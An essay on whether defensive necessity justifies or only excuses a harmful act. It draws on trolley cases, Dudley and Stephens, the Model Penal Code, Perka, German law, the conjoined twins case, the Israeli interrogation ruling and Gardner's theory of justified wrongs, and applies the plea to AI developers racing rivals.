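# Does defensive necessity remove the wrong in a harmful act, or only move it?

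## What a plea of defensive necessity claims

Defensive necessity is the plea of a person who has harmed someone, or put someone at risk, to ward off a danger to himself or to others. Whoever makes the plea admits the harm and answers that something worse would have happened otherwise. It comes up in criminal trials, in lawsuits over damaged property and in disputes between states, and moral philosophers have argued about it for decades. (German lawyers use the term more narrowly, for harm done to the source of the danger.)

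The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) begins with a man who is trying to kill another because he envies his success. The victim can save his own life only by throwing a grenade that will kill the attacker. Almost everybody except strict pacifists thinks the victim is permitted to throw it.

The same article discusses a case that Philippa Foot devised and Judith Jarvis Thomson reworked. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. A rescuer can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill a workman who has nothing to do with the danger.

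A developer might build a dangerous technology first because it believes a rival with weaker safeguards is about to build it. This exposes other people to some risk, but the developer expects the rival's version to expose them to more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence, calls this "benevolent preemption". Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic reasons similarly about its own work.

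All three agents can give the same explanation, that the alternative was worse. But the attacker caused the danger and the workman did not, while the developer may be putting at risk the people it means to protect.

### Wrongs, blame and two kinds of defence

A wrong is a breach of a duty, usually one owed to a particular person. To blame someone is to hold him at fault for a wrong. Kelly (2018), in *What Is an Excuse*, treats wrongness as a judgment about the act and blame as a judgment about the agent, so someone can act wrongly without being to blame. On the account in *Excuse, justification and collapse*, wrongness depends on how strong the case against an act really is, while blame depends on how the agent dealt with that case, and above all on whether she cared too little about other people's interests. Philosophers dispute whether breaching a duty for a good enough reason is still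 a wrong.

The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, sorts defences by the answers people give when asked why they hit a man. "I had to protect myself" is a justification, a claim that hitting him was, all things considered, the right thing to do. "I finally lost my temper" is an excuse. The speaker concedes that hitting him was not right but presents it as an understandable human reaction. Someone who answers that a new medicine left him with no idea what he was doing offers neither, because he denies that he was responsible at all.

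"Justified" can also simply mean "not forbidden". Edwards (2025), in *Justification as Excuse Plus*, distinguishes this broad sense from a narrower one, in which the agent must have a reason for the act that the reasons against it do not defeat. Someone who goes out for a late drink when she has better reason to sleep does nothing forbidden, but she has no justification in the narrow sense. Someone who pleads necessity offers a reason for the act, such as saving the victim's life, saving the five on the track, or preventing a worse technology from appearing. If the plea is a claim of justification at all, it is therefore a claim in the narrow sense.

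An excuse depends on the agent's reasoning. In Edwards's example, a man rushes at someone, shouting and waving a samurai sword, but he poses no threat. The person facing him has good reason to believe that she must kill him to survive, and she kills him. Edwards holds that she had no reason to kill him, only good reason to think she had one, so she has an excuse but not a justification. He grants that this way of counting reasons is controversial.

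Necessity is hard to classify as either a justification or an excuse. Gardner imagines a fire engine that runs a red light on its way to a fire and causes a serious accident. He thinks that legal systems may differ on whether the driver acted rightly in an emergency or only understandably under pressure, and that the answer may vary within a single system depending on how fast the driver was going.

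*Excuse, justification and collapse* raises a deeper worry with the example of a witness who lies in court because a mobster has threatened to slash her face. Most people would call her defence an excuse. But if the law is lenient enough to acquit her out of sympathy, we could describe her act more narrowly, as lying under a threat that many people could not withstand, and call that permissible. It seems any excuse could be redescribed this way. The paper replies that, in criminal law, a legislature may properly give more weight to honest testimony than it would be fair to expect of a frightened witness. Outside the law, it finds no reply that avoids taking sides on what makes acts wrong. A judge deciding whether an act was permissible or only forgivable will therefore need moral argument as well as definitions.

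The word "necessity" has two uses. As a plea, it is the claim that one did harm to avert a greater harm. As a condition, it is the requirement that no less harmful means would have worked. Someone can make the plea sincerely and still fail the condition. A victim who could have stopped an attacker by breaking his arm did not need to kill him, and a rescuer who could have sent the trolley down an empty side track did not need to send it at the workman. The developer's act has to be compared with other measures that might have lowered the risk, such as making an agreement with the rival or helping with its safeguards.

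Defence of others means harming someone to protect a third person from a threat, as when a passer-by throws the grenade on the victim's behalf. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one natural view is that she may do so for the same reason the victim may: the attacker has no right against being killed in these circumstances, and anyone suitably placed may act on that fact. The attacker is called liable to defensive harm, because through his own conduct he has lost the right not to be harmed to avert the threat. The workman still has that right, so the rescuer, who also protects third persons, has to rely on a lesser-evil justification, which permits harming someone who keeps his right only if the harm averted is much greater. The developer seems to need this more demanding justification too, since the risk falls on people who have done nothing to make themselves liable.

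### What a judge may conclude

Someone who judges the plea, in court or out of it, can arrive at any of five results.

1. The agent did no wrong. This is the usual verdict on the victim with the grenade. The attacker has no standing to complain and no claim to compensation, and he certainly may not fight back.

2. The agent did wrong but is not to blame. The woman who killed the harmless swordsman breached a duty to him, and nobody could reasonably have expected her to act otherwise.

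3. The act was permissible, but the agent still owes something. Many people think that someone should compensate the workman's family even if the rescuer was right to turn the trolley. Gardner (2002), in *In Defence of Defences*, holds that duties to show regret, to apologise and to make reparation often follow an act with a complete justification.

4. The wrong lies with someone else or in an earlier act. If the trolley ran away because a driver never set the brake, the person who wronged the workman may be that driver and not the rescuer.

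5. The plea fails. Perhaps the danger was not real, or a milder measure would have worked, or the harm was out of proportion to the good. Outside a courtroom a plea can also fail by degrees, as Gardner points out, because everyday morality has no equivalent of the all-or-nothing conviction.

Several of these can hold at once. Suppose the rescuer is also the driver who forgot the brake ten minutes earlier. Turning the trolley may still be the best thing he can do, but he may have wronged the workman by forgetting the brake. Even in the attack, where the victim seems to do nothing wrong, the attacker does. So when the plea at first appears to remove a wrong, it often moves it to another person, an earlier moment or an unmet obligation.

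### Who has a stake in the answer

A defendant who succeeds with either a justification or an excuse goes free, so the value of distinguishing them is open to question. *Justification versus Excuse* records that the drafters of the American Model Penal Code doubted the gain was worth the added complexity. Gardner argues that the distinction matters because a court cannot develop the law intelligently, or treat the people before it properly, unless it understands why something counts as a defence. The distinction also matters to people who are not on trial.

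The victim is the most obvious of them. *Justification*, an encyclopedia article on criminal law theory, compares a police officer who uses necessary force in a valid arrest with an insane assailant. The officer has a justification, so the suspect may not resist in self-defence. The assailant has at most an excuse, so the person he attacks may fight back. Moral philosophers find the case of the workman harder, since he keeps his right not to be killed even though the rescuer has a good reason to act against it. Some think he may use force to stop the rescuer, and others think he may not.

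The distinction also matters for third parties. On the usual view, they may help with a justified act and may not use force to prevent it, while they may use force to prevent a merely excused act and may not help with it. A neighbour who knows that the swordsman is harmless should not hand the frightened woman a gun, however understandable her fear, and may hold her back. *Justification* adds the case of a man who shouts encouragement to an attacker whom a court later finds insane. The article favours still treating the assault as an offence, so that the man can be guilty of aiding it. In the developer's case, the third parties are employees, investors, suppliers and officials. If the plea amounts to a justification, an engineer may rely on it to join the project. If the developer has only made an understandable mistake about the rival, that mistake does not excuse an engineer who knows better.

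People may also later treat the act as a precedent. A justification extends to anyone in the same circumstances. An excuse is not meant to give anyone permission, but it can have that effect, as Dan-Cohen (1984) explains in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*. He imagines a society in which the public and its officials live in separate soundproof chambers. The public hears only conduct rules, such as the ban on theft, and the officials hear only decision rules, which govern whom they punish. The officials could spare people who broke the law under threat without weakening the law, because the public would not hear of it. In real societies the public hears of at least some of this leniency, and some people will take the likelihood of it into account before they act.

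This problem is worse for the developer's plea. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) raises it about an imagined company that mistreats an emulated human mind and defends itself by pointing to its competitors. If every company reasons this way, together they drive the race that each cites as its reason, whereas the race would slow and the reason would weaken if none did. The paper does not treat this objection as decisive, and it isn't, because a rival may be reckless even if the argument would be ruinous as a general policy. Still, anyone who accepts the plea from one developer should expect others to make it too, and should count that against accepting it.

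### The order of the questions

*Justification* sets out the settled sequence of questions that criminal lawyers ask: whether the act broke a valid norm, if so whether the breach was unjustified, and if so whether it was also unexcused. A single "no" ends the inquiry, which suits a court that has to decide whether to punish. Someone who wants to find out where the wrong lies has to continue after the acquittal and ask more questions.

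The first question is whether the plea is a justification or an excuse, because that determines what the agent has to show. A justification depends mainly on the facts, such as whether there was an attack or whether the five would have died. An excuse depends mainly on what the agent could reasonably believe and withstand. The two are still connected. Gardner held that one must understand justification before one can understand excuse, but Edwards explores a view, which he also finds in Gardner's later work, that makes justification depend partly on excuse. On this view, an agent has a justification only if she had an undefeated reason and would have had an excuse if that reason had been missing. Edwards tests it on an eye surgeon who operates in the belief that her patient has not consented, when in fact he has. His consent made the operation acceptable, but she has no justification on this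 view because she would have had no excuse without it. A developer who built for the money, and discovered only afterwards that the rival was reckless, would lack a justification for the same reason. On a simpler view that looks only at the facts, both would be justified.

Next the judge should ask whether the act infringed a right. Infringing a right means acting against it, permissibly or not, and an infringement is a violation only if it is impermissible. In the grenade case, killing the attacker infringes none of his rights if he is liable to be killed, but in the trolley case, killing the workman does infringe his. This leads to the question of who bears the harm, which greatly affects proportionality, the requirement that the harm done not be too great for the harm averted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the common intuition that one may kill many members of a gang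 to save a single victim, but may kill one innocent person only to save considerably more than one.

The judge should next consider the necessity condition, which is whether anything milder would have worked, and only then ask how the danger arose. Someone who starts with the forgotten brake may condemn the rescuer for turning the trolley, when turning it was right and his fault was forgetting the brake earlier. The judge should take the same care with a developer whose earlier work helped start the race it now says it must win.

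What the agent owes comes last because it depends on everything before it, but one obligation applies from the start. Gardner argues that a wrongdoer must come forward with a justification even when the wrong is fully justified. On that view, a developer that calls its technology the lesser danger owes its reasons to the people it has exposed to that danger, even when those reasons are good.

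## Whether the law treats necessity as a justification or an excuse

Legal systems disagree about whether necessity justifies an act or only excuses it. English judges rejected the defence in 1884, in a case that lawyers still use as a starting point. The American Model Penal Code treats necessity as a justification, the Supreme Court of Canada treats it as an excuse, and German law has one defence of each kind. The classification also affects people other than the defendant, because it helps determine who may join in the act and who may resist it.

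### The killing of Richard Parker

In July 1884 a storm sank an English yacht in the South Atlantic. Its crew, Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens, a seaman named Brooks and a seventeen-year-old boy, Richard Parker, escaped in an open boat with two tins of turnips and no fresh water. They caught a turtle, but after eating it they had no food left. By the twentieth day Parker was lying in the bottom of the boat, weak from hunger and drinking seawater. Dudley killed him with Stephens's agreement, although Brooks had objected. The three men lived on the body until a ship picked them up four days later.

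The jurors at Exeter found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten the boy, and that he was likely to have died before them. They left it to the judges to decide whether these facts amounted to murder. In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, five judges of the Queen's Bench Division unanimously found both men guilty of murder, and Lord Coleridge delivered their judgment.

Much of the judgment reviews older authorities. Coleridge concluded that nearly all the English writers who allowed killing from "necessity" meant self-defence against violence, and Parker had threatened nobody. The exception was Francis Bacon, who thought that a drowning man might push another off a plank that could hold only one. Coleridge replied that Bacon cited no authority for this and that, as a broad rule, it was not the law.

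He then argued from principle that there is no absolute necessity to stay alive, since a captain may have to die for his crew and a soldier for his country. He asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" and by what measure anyone would compare the value of lives. If necessity did permit killing, he argued, the person who stood to gain would be the one to judge it. The men had picked the weakest of the four, though it was no more necessary to kill him than one of the others. Mr Justice Grove added that if the men were justified in killing Parker, then without a rescue two of the survivors could justifiably kill the third, and the stronger of the last two could kill the weaker.

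Drawing lots would answer the complaint that the men chose the weakest, but it would not show that they were allowed to kill an innocent person at all. Coleridge also disapproved of lots. He mentioned an American decision that sailors could not throw passengers overboard to save themselves, and agreed with the result, but he found it strange that the court had wanted a ballot to choose the victims.

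The judges did not separate justification from excuse. At one point Coleridge asked whether the killing "can be justified by some well-recognised excuse". He acknowledged that ordinary people might have given way too, which is the usual basis for an excuse. "We are often compelled to set up standards we cannot reach ourselves," he wrote. But he would not let sympathy change the definition of murder, and he left mercy to the Crown. The court sentenced Dudley and Stephens to death, but the Crown commuted the sentence to six months' imprisonment, treating them much as if they had an excuse.

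### The lesser evil in the Model Penal Code

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, practising lawyers and scholars, adopted its model criminal code in 1962 for state legislatures to copy or adapt. Section 3.02 of the *Model Penal Code* (1985), headed "Choice of Evils", is the standard statement of necessity as a justification. Its first subsection states a general rule with three conditions.

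The general rule justifies an act if the person believed it was necessary to prevent harm or evil to himself or someone else. The danger can come from a storm or a person, and it can threaten property as well as life. The rule does not require an emergency or exclude killing. Thomas Morawetz points out in his article on necessity in *Justification* that older statutes often limited the defence to natural dangers and to harm short of death.

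Condition (a) requires the harm avoided to be greater than the harm the law defining the offence aims to prevent. The actor's belief does not determine whether it is. Someone who burns a neighbour's field to stop a forest fire from reaching a town has to show that losing the town would be worse than losing the field. A captain who saves a cargo of paintings and lets his passengers drown has no defence, even if he sincerely values the paintings more.

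This condition is central to the defence and the hardest part to apply. Counting lives would favour Dudley and Stephens, since one death may have saved three people, and *Justification* notes that modern statutes mostly allow that kind of argument. But counting would also favour a surgeon who kidnaps a healthy man and uses his organs to save eight patients. Morawetz thinks necessity is clearly no defence there, and suggests that the donor, unlike people in a lifeboat, was in no danger until the surgeon chose him. That may be the right distinction, but it isn't contained in the words "harm or evil", so a judge needs a view about rights before she can say which evil is greater.

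Condition (b) excludes cases for which the law already has a specific rule. The Hawaii Penal Code's *Commentary on §703-302* reports a case in which an appeal court held that a defendant could not have the jury consider choice of evils, because the self-defence rules in the state's code already covered his situation. Without this condition, a person who failed the test for self-defence, perhaps because he could safely have retreated, could still try the vaguer choice-of-evils defence.

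Under condition (c), the defence also fails if the legislature has plainly decided to exclude it. A government that has gone to war has already judged that fighting is better than not fighting, so protesters cannot ask a jury to judge otherwise. Medical marijuana is harder, since a court has to work out whether the legislators who banned the drug had patients in mind. (A separate subsection restricts the defence for people who carelessly caused the emergency.)

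A successful defense under section 3.02 settles only the criminal case. The American Law Institute added a rule that a justification does not remove any civil remedy the victim has. A freezing hiker who breaks into a cabin commits no crime, but the owner may still be able to sue her for the damage to the door.

Fewer states have adopted the section than its fame suggests. By the institute's count, the code as a whole influenced 34 new state codes between 1962 and 1983. But Hoffheimer, in *Codifying Necessity*, found that the federal government and most states have enacted no general necessity defence, and that the states with one restrict it heavily. He calls the code's version "bad law almost everywhere". New York's statute, for example, applies only in an emergency, when an injury is imminent through no fault of the actor and the harm avoided clearly outweighs the harm done, judged by ordinary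 standards of intelligence and morality. Legislators seem to have liked the idea of a lesser-evil justification but been less willing to trust people with it.

### Perka and the lack of a real choice

The leading case for the opposite view is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984). A ship carrying marijuana from Colombia to Alaska developed engine trouble in bad weather, headed for the Canadian coast and ran aground. The captain feared it would capsize and ordered the crew to unload the cargo. Canadian prosecutors charged the men with importing it. They answered that they had never meant to bring anything into Canada, and a jury acquitted them.

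The Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial but confirmed that Canadian law has a defence of necessity. Smuggling did not disqualify the men from pleading it. The trial judge had erred by leaving out the question of whether the men had any reasonable legal alternative to unloading the drugs.

Justice Dickson, for the majority, held that necessity is an excuse. Galloway's *Necessity as a Justification* sets out Dickson's two reasons for not calling it a justification. The first was that no legal system could entitle people to break the law whenever they believed it conflicted with a higher social value, because the law would then depend on each person's opinions. The second was that judges would have to second-guess the legislature by weighing the policies behind its prohibitions. Treating necessity as an excuse seemed to avoid both problems, because the act remains wrong and nobody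 has to decide whether breaking the law was a good idea.

On this view, necessity excuses the act because the person had no real choice. Dickson's example was a lost climber who breaks into a cabin because he is about to freeze to death. The climber controls his hands and could in theory stay outside, but his act is "remorselessly compelled by normal human instincts", and it would be unjust to punish him for it. Dickson limited the excuse to cases where the peril is clear and imminent, obeying the law is demonstrably impossible, and the harm done is less than the harm avoided.

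Galloway rejects both reasons against a justification. A court that recognised one would ask whether the act was justifiable, and the defendant's opinion would not decide that. Judges might disagree about the answer, but they would disagree at least as much about whether an act was instinctive, or whether the instinct was normal. As for the legislature, he compares a judge to a servant who has been told not to disturb his master and then discovers that the house is on fire. Anyone who carries out instructions sensibly has to consider their purpose.

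Galloway also objects to the excuse itself. Suppose the climber is in no danger but breaks into the cabin to get help for someone else. Dickson wanted the excuse to cover him too, and counted altruism among the instincts that can compel people. Galloway replies that if the climber couldn't help it, we have no reason to praise him, though he obviously acted well. Galloway thinks we let both climbers off because saving a life is worth encouraging even if it means breaking a door, and that talk of compulsion hides this judgment.

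Dickson's limits raise another difficulty. Galloway finds it bizarre to require that an act be both the only thing the person could realistically do and the better of two options. If "impossible" means only that no lawful option was reasonable, the two requirements are more compatible than he allows. His objection to the proportionality limit is stronger. Someone under torture may reach a point where they would do anything to stop the pain, even destroy a city. If necessity rests on the limits of human endurance, they should have an excuse, but under Dickson's rule they would not. That rule makes sense only if the court is also judging the merits of the act, which it said it wanted to avoid.

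Justice Wilson, in a separate opinion, would have allowed a justification where two legal duties conflict. On her view, a parent who has a duty to rescue her child may steal a life jacket to do it, but someone who steals one to save a stranger remains culpable, though he deserves praise. Galloway replies that we can't tell from legal texts which of two duties matters more, so even the parent's case requires a moral judgment from outside the law.

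His own proposal also differs from the American one. He treats a justification as a permission, and a permitted act need not produce the better outcome. He argues that a worker in the path of a runaway trolley may turn it towards a single fellow worker, because people may give their own lives some extra weight. He would still convict Dudley and Stephens, because they created a new threat to Parker rather than redirecting an existing one.

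### Two defences in German law

The German Criminal Code provides for necessity both as a justification, in section 34, and as an excuse, in section 35. A defendant who fails under the first may succeed under the second. Both require a present danger that the person could not have averted in any other way.

| | Section 34 (justification) | Section 35 (excuse) |
|---|---|---|
| Interests in danger | Life, limb, liberty, honour, property or another legal interest | Life, limb or liberty |
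| Whom the agent may protect | Anyone | Himself, a relative or someone close to him |
| Balance of harms | The interest protected must substantially outweigh the one harmed | No such test, but the law may expect him to accept the danger |
| Result | The act is not unlawful | The act is unlawful, but the agent acts without guilt |

Section 34 also requires that the act be an adequate means of averting the danger, and the Civil Code has its own rules for damage to property. The climber at the cabin is an easy case for justification, since his life substantially outweighs a door. Section 34 would not cover Dudley and Stephens, because on the prevailing German view one innocent life cannot outweigh another, and the number of lives saved makes no difference.

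Section 35 of the German Criminal Code might excuse Dudley and Stephens, because they were in danger of death and acted to save themselves. The section withholds the excuse from people whose legal position requires them to accept the danger, so Dudley, as captain, could have lost it even if Stephens did not. A bystander who turns a trolley away from five strangers and toward one has a weaker defence than either man. Section 34 does not let him justify the act by weighing five lives against one, and section 35 protects only people who act for themselves or for someone close to them. German lawyers have discussed an unwritten excuse for such cases.

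The difference between sections 34 and 35 matters most for other people. Under the German code, a person is guilty of aiding or inducing a crime only if the main act was unlawful, so helping someone who acts under section 34 is not an offence. But an act under section 35 remains unlawful, and a court judges each participant by his own guilt. A well-fed sailor in a second boat who had thrown Dudley a knife could have been guilty of aiding the killing even if a court excused Dudley.

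Whether necessity justifies or only excuses an act also determines whether anyone may resist it in self-defence. German law permits self-defence against a present unlawful attack. The owner of the cabin may not use force against the freezing climber in self-defence, because the break-in is justified and therefore not unlawful. Parker could have fought Dudley off, and anyone else in the boat could have helped him, because Dudley's attack was unlawful even if necessity excused it.

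American law under the model code reaches similar results in a different way. Someone who gives in to threats can plead duress, which the American Law Institute treats separately from choice of evils. The code allows self-defence against "unlawful force", which it defines to include force for which the attacker has a defence such as duress. So the victim may resist an attacker who is acting only because a gangster has threatened to kill the attacker's children. The usual rule about helpers also applies, though *Justification* notes that someone who helps a person acting under duress may escape guilt if he was under duress too.

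### The conjoined twins

In 2000 the English Court of Appeal had to decide in *Re A* whether surgeons could separate conjoined twins, whom the judges called Jodie and Mary. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, and Jodie's heart was pumping blood for both. Doctors expected the strain to kill both girls within months. Separation would give Jodie a good chance of a normal life but would kill Mary almost at once. Their parents, devout Catholics, refused consent.

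All three judges held that the operation would be lawful, for different reasons. Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity. He required that the act be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, that the surgeons do no more than was reasonably necessary, and that the evil inflicted not be disproportionate to the evil avoided. He thought *Dudley and Stephens* did not rule this out, because nobody had to select a victim. Mary was bound to die soon whatever anyone did, and only Jodie could be saved.

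Lord Justice Ward emphasised that the doctors owed conflicting duties to the two girls and could not fulfil both. He also compared the operation to self-defence, since Mary, though entirely innocent, was slowly killing her sister. Lord Justice Robert Walker gave weight to the fact that the surgeons' purpose was not to kill Mary. Ward confined the ruling to cases where one person's continued life will inevitably kill another within a short time, and where only that other person can survive. When the surgeons operated that November, Mary died and Jodie survived.

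An excuse like the one in *Perka* could not have covered the surgeons. They had weeks to think and were in no danger themselves. Nobody could say that instinct compelled them, and they could have declined to operate. They needed a ruling in advance that the operation was permissible, and the court gave them one.

That ruling fits poorly with *Dudley and Stephens*, despite Brooke's distinction, because Parker, too, was likely to die before the others. But the jurors at Exeter could say only that his death was likely, and a ship might have appeared the next morning. The doctors could predict Mary's death with far more confidence. The judges who decided whether the killing was necessary also had nothing to gain from it, which answers Coleridge's worry about leaving that decision to the person who would benefit.

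### A defence after the fact and authority beforehand

In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), the Supreme Court of Israel considered whether officials could turn necessity into a standing permission. The General Security Service's internal directives allowed its interrogators to use physical force on people it suspected of terrorism. Interrogators could shake a suspect violently, or tie him for hours to a low, tilted chair with a sack over his head and loud music playing. Two civil rights organisations and several people the service had interrogated challenged these methods.

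The state relied on the necessity defence in Israel's penal law. It gave the example of a suspect who knows where a bomb is hidden and will not say. The state argued that an interrogator who forced the information out of him would commit no crime, because he would be choosing the lesser evil. It also argued that society should encourage such acts, and that the interrogator's superiors could therefore instruct him about when to perform them.

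Court President Aharon Barak accepted much of this for the sake of argument. He was prepared to assume that an interrogator on trial could plead necessity, even if the bomb was not about to go off. If the explosion was certain and there was no other way to prevent it, the need to act could be immediate although the danger was days or weeks away.

But Barak denied that the state's conclusion followed. The defence exists for a person who must improvise in an emergency no one could plan for, while directives are general rules for situations that officials expect to recur. If the service could foresee these interrogations well enough to regulate them, the legislature could decide whether to allow them. Under the rule of law, only a statute can permit officials to infringe human rights. He held that exempting an act from punishment does not authorise it. The court ruled that the service had no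 authority to use the methods.

The state argued that necessity was a justification, but the court did not need to decide whether it was. Even if an interrogator had acted rightly in one emergency, his superiors would not have gained the power to order the same act in future. A justification can cover a single act without authorizing an institution to make a practice of it, a distinction that the labels "justification" and "excuse" leave out. *Re A* is consistent with this, because the judges approved one operation on two patients whose circumstances they knew in detail.

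In practice, a defence is harder to separate from a permission. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's summary of the judgment, the Attorney General may set guidelines for himself on when not to prosecute interrogators who acted from necessity. An interrogator who knows those guidelines has something close to a promise. This is the problem Dan-Cohen described, in which rules meant for officials reach the people whose conduct the officials judge. The dispute returned to the Supreme Court of Israel in *Firas Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018), in which a man who claimed that the service's interrogators had tortured him named the Attorney General among the respondents.

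### Whether the label matters

Several scholars doubt that the law needs to sort its defences into justifications and excuses. Kent Greenawalt, who had led the team that wrote the model code's explanatory notes, argued in *The Perplexing Borders of Justification and Excuse* (1984) that Anglo-American criminal law should not try to draw the line systematically. The features people associate with a justification, such as the act being warranted and others being allowed to help, don't always occur together. Miriam Gur-Arye has questioned whether the law should divide necessity into two defences, and Douglas Husak has questioned whether the classification of one person's defence can settle what his helpers deserve. *Justification* reports a more radical view from Colvin and Parry, who think that necessity and duress both ultimately depend on a moral assessment of the person who acted.

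Helpers are a good test of these doubts. Suppose a man passes petrol to a neighbour who is burning a field to stop a forest fire, but he knows nothing about the fire and only wants to see the field's owner ruined. Under the usual rule he goes free because the burning was justified, though he has none of the reasons that justified it. Husak's doubt seems right here. Treating necessity as an excuse does not settle every helper's liability either. A woman who helps her brother commit a crime to save his life may have her own excuse under section 35, because he is a relative, but she needs one only because his act was unlawful. The classification therefore determines which helpers need a defence, even where it does not determine whose defence should succeed.

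Whether necessity is a justification or an excuse matters less for compensation. Under the model code, a justification does not affect civil claims, so the criminal verdict does not settle whether anyone must pay the owner of the burnt field. The Israeli judgment also supports the sceptics, because the interrogators' superiors lacked authority whether the defence was a justification or an excuse.

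The sceptics' case is weakest on whether a victim may resist. The model code avoids the words "justification" and "excuse" when it defines unlawful force, but it still has to separate defences that make force lawful from defences that only spare the person who used it. A victim has to know which kind applies before any trial, and often within seconds. If Brooks had pulled Dudley off Parker, English, Canadian and German law would all have treated Brooks as defending the boy against a wrongful attack. The result under the model code is less certain. If a court accepted that one death to save three was the lesser evil, Dudley's force would have been lawful, and Brooks could not have relied on the ordinary right to defend another person against it.

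## Whether a justified harm still wrongs its victim

When a court accepts a plea of justification, it acquits the defendant without deciding whether he wronged the person he harmed. Most people think a rescuer may turn a runaway trolley onto a side track to save others, but the workman killed there did nothing to bring it on himself.

Suppose the workman survives with a crushed leg. If the rescuer was justified in turning the trolley, the workman would be mistaken to say that the rescuer should have left the switch alone. But he might say instead, "You probably had to do it, but you did it to me, and you owe me an answer." Philosophers disagree about whether this milder complaint has any basis.

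### The closure view

Gardner uses the term "closure view" for the claim that an act is wrong only if it is wrong all things considered, counting the reasons for it as well as the reasons against it. In the trolley case, if the five lives outweigh the workman's, turning the trolley is not wrong. The five lives can't also justify a wrong, because they have already been counted in showing that there wasn't one. On this view, "justified wrongdoing" is therefore a contradiction in terms. People who hold it may call turning the trolley "prima facie wrong", but they mean only that it looks wrong to someone who has not yet heard about the five.

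Gardner finds the simplest version of the closure view in the utilitarians, who decide whether an act was wrong by summing its results for everyone. Kant took the closure view for granted, and he also held that a person acts wrongly whenever she fails to do what any moral reason supports. If moral reasons could conflict, someone who followed the stronger one would still act wrongly by neglecting the weaker, even though she had acted rightly all things considered. The closure view rules that out, so Kant concluded that moral reasons never conflict. A follower of Kant would have to say that the rescuer has only one real duty, either to spare the workman or to save the five, and that the other only seems to be one.

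The view has practical appeal. Someone at the switch who asks whether it would be wrong to turn it wants to know what to do, and "yes, it would be wrong, and you should do it" is not much help. Criminal lawyers often think the same way. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart treated killing in self-defence as an exception to the general rule against killing. With every exception written into that rule, a person who killed in self-defence would not have broken it and would have nothing to justify.

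On this view, the rescuer did not wrong the workman, and so owes him no more of an answer than a passer-by does. The workman has suffered a terrible harm, and he may have a complaint against whoever let the trolley run away. The rescuer may feel sorry for him, and may even think it fair that someone should pay his medical bills.

The closure view is hard to accept because it puts turning the trolley onto a workman in the same class as turning it onto an empty track. *Justification* contrasts killing a fly, which needs no justification because no rule forbids it, with killing an attacker, which does. Turning the trolley onto the workman also seems to need justification. Supporters of the closure view can reply that people ask for the rescuer's reason only to find out whether he did wrong. But then a good reason should end their interest, and the workman, who may have known about the five all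 along, still seems entitled to something from the rescuer.

### Gardner's case for justified wrongs

Gardner argues in *Justifications and Reasons* that nobody has to justify an act that has nothing against it, so anyone who offers a justification accepts that there were reasons against what she did. Her justification is complete if the reasons she gives in favour are strong enough to prevail, and partial if they count for something but not enough.

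The argument depends on Gardner's claim that an outweighed reason "still continues to exert its rational appeal". Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend for lunch. If he calls it off, that cancels her reason to go. If she passes a car crash on the way and stops to help, she still has that reason, but her reason to stay outweighs it. In the trolley case, the workman could perhaps have cancelled the rescuer's duty not to crush him by agreeing to be hit, but he did not agree. The five lives may outweigh that duty, but they do not cancel it.

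If the duty survives, the rescuer breaches it when he turns the trolley, and a breach of duty is a wrong. Whether he had good enough reason to commit that wrong is a separate question. This reverses the order of explanation in the closure view. For Gardner, a prima facie wrong is simply a wrong, and an act is wrong all things considered if it is a wrong without a justification. W. D. Ross, who coined the term "prima facie duty", never settled which of the two ideas he meant.

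Gardner thinks this explains why the law has defences. A defendant who says she hit the victim to protect herself admits the offence and gives her reason for it, whereas one who says she never touched him denies the offence. Gardner thinks lawyers who treat this difference as a technicality are looking only at who gets punished. In his view, the first job of a criminal court is to identify wrongs in public and let responsible people answer for them, and punishment is legitimate only because that happens first.

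An example in *Justification* supports him. A patient hits his doctor, not knowing that the doctor was about to kill him by injecting air into his veins. Most Western legal systems would not let the patient plead self-defence, because he was not responding to the danger. By contrast, a man who shoots a corpse, believing it to be a sleeping enemy, has not committed homicide. If self-defence were just another limit on the rule against attacking people, the facts alone should clear the patient, as they clear the man who shot the corpse. A supporter of Hart could say that this limit applies only if the person knows about the attack. But it is simpler to suppose that self-defence is a reason for breaking the rule, and that the patient cannot rely on a reason he did not have.

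Gardner admits that his account of criminal courts assumes, but does not prove, that a wrong can be justified. Kant and the utilitarians hoped that someone who reasoned perfectly would never do wrong. Gardner prefers an older view, which he associates with Aristotle and Aeschylus, that a person can make no mistake and still have to do something that leaves a blemish on her life. In Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, for example, the king must either kill his daughter or abandon the fleet he commands. Even if he is right to choose the fleet, killing his daughter leaves a blemish on his life. Gardner calls the loss of this idea a major mistake in the history of moral philosophy, though he does not try to prove that in detail.

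The woman who stopped at the crash clearly has more to explain to her friend than if he had called off the lunch himself, so her reason to meet him still counts even though it was outweighed. Alan Norrie, a critic of Kantian thinking in criminal law, holds instead that a defeated reason is cancelled, which would mean she has no more to explain in the first case than in the second.

A more serious problem is that a reason against turning the trolley can survive without the rescuer wronging the workman. A farmer who fells an ancient oak to stop a fire still has a reason to regret it, but he has not wronged the oak. Gardner himself says that wrongs are not the only things that need a justification. So besides showing that something still counts against turning the trolley, he must show that it is a duty and that the rescuer owes it to the workman. On Gardner's account, a woman who kills her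 attacker in self-defence admits a criminal wrong and justifies it. Yet on the usual view she does not wrong the attacker, because he is liable to be killed.

Gardner's view also has an awkward consequence for the person at the switch. He ranks the possibilities by how they reflect on the agent, with doing no wrong first, doing wrong with a justification second, and doing wrong with only an excuse below that. In *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022) defend the standard view among philosophers who reject consequentialism, that a lesser-evil justification usually gives a person an extra option without taking any away. If they are right, the rescuer may turn the trolley or leave it alone. Leaving it alone would rank higher, because he would do no wrong, even though five people would die. It would be perverse for a theory of wrongdoing to recommend that. Gardner can reply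 that the wrong to the workman is already among the reasons against turning the trolley, and that the rescuer should not count it again as a mark against himself. That seems correct, but it also means the ranking can't help him decide what to do.

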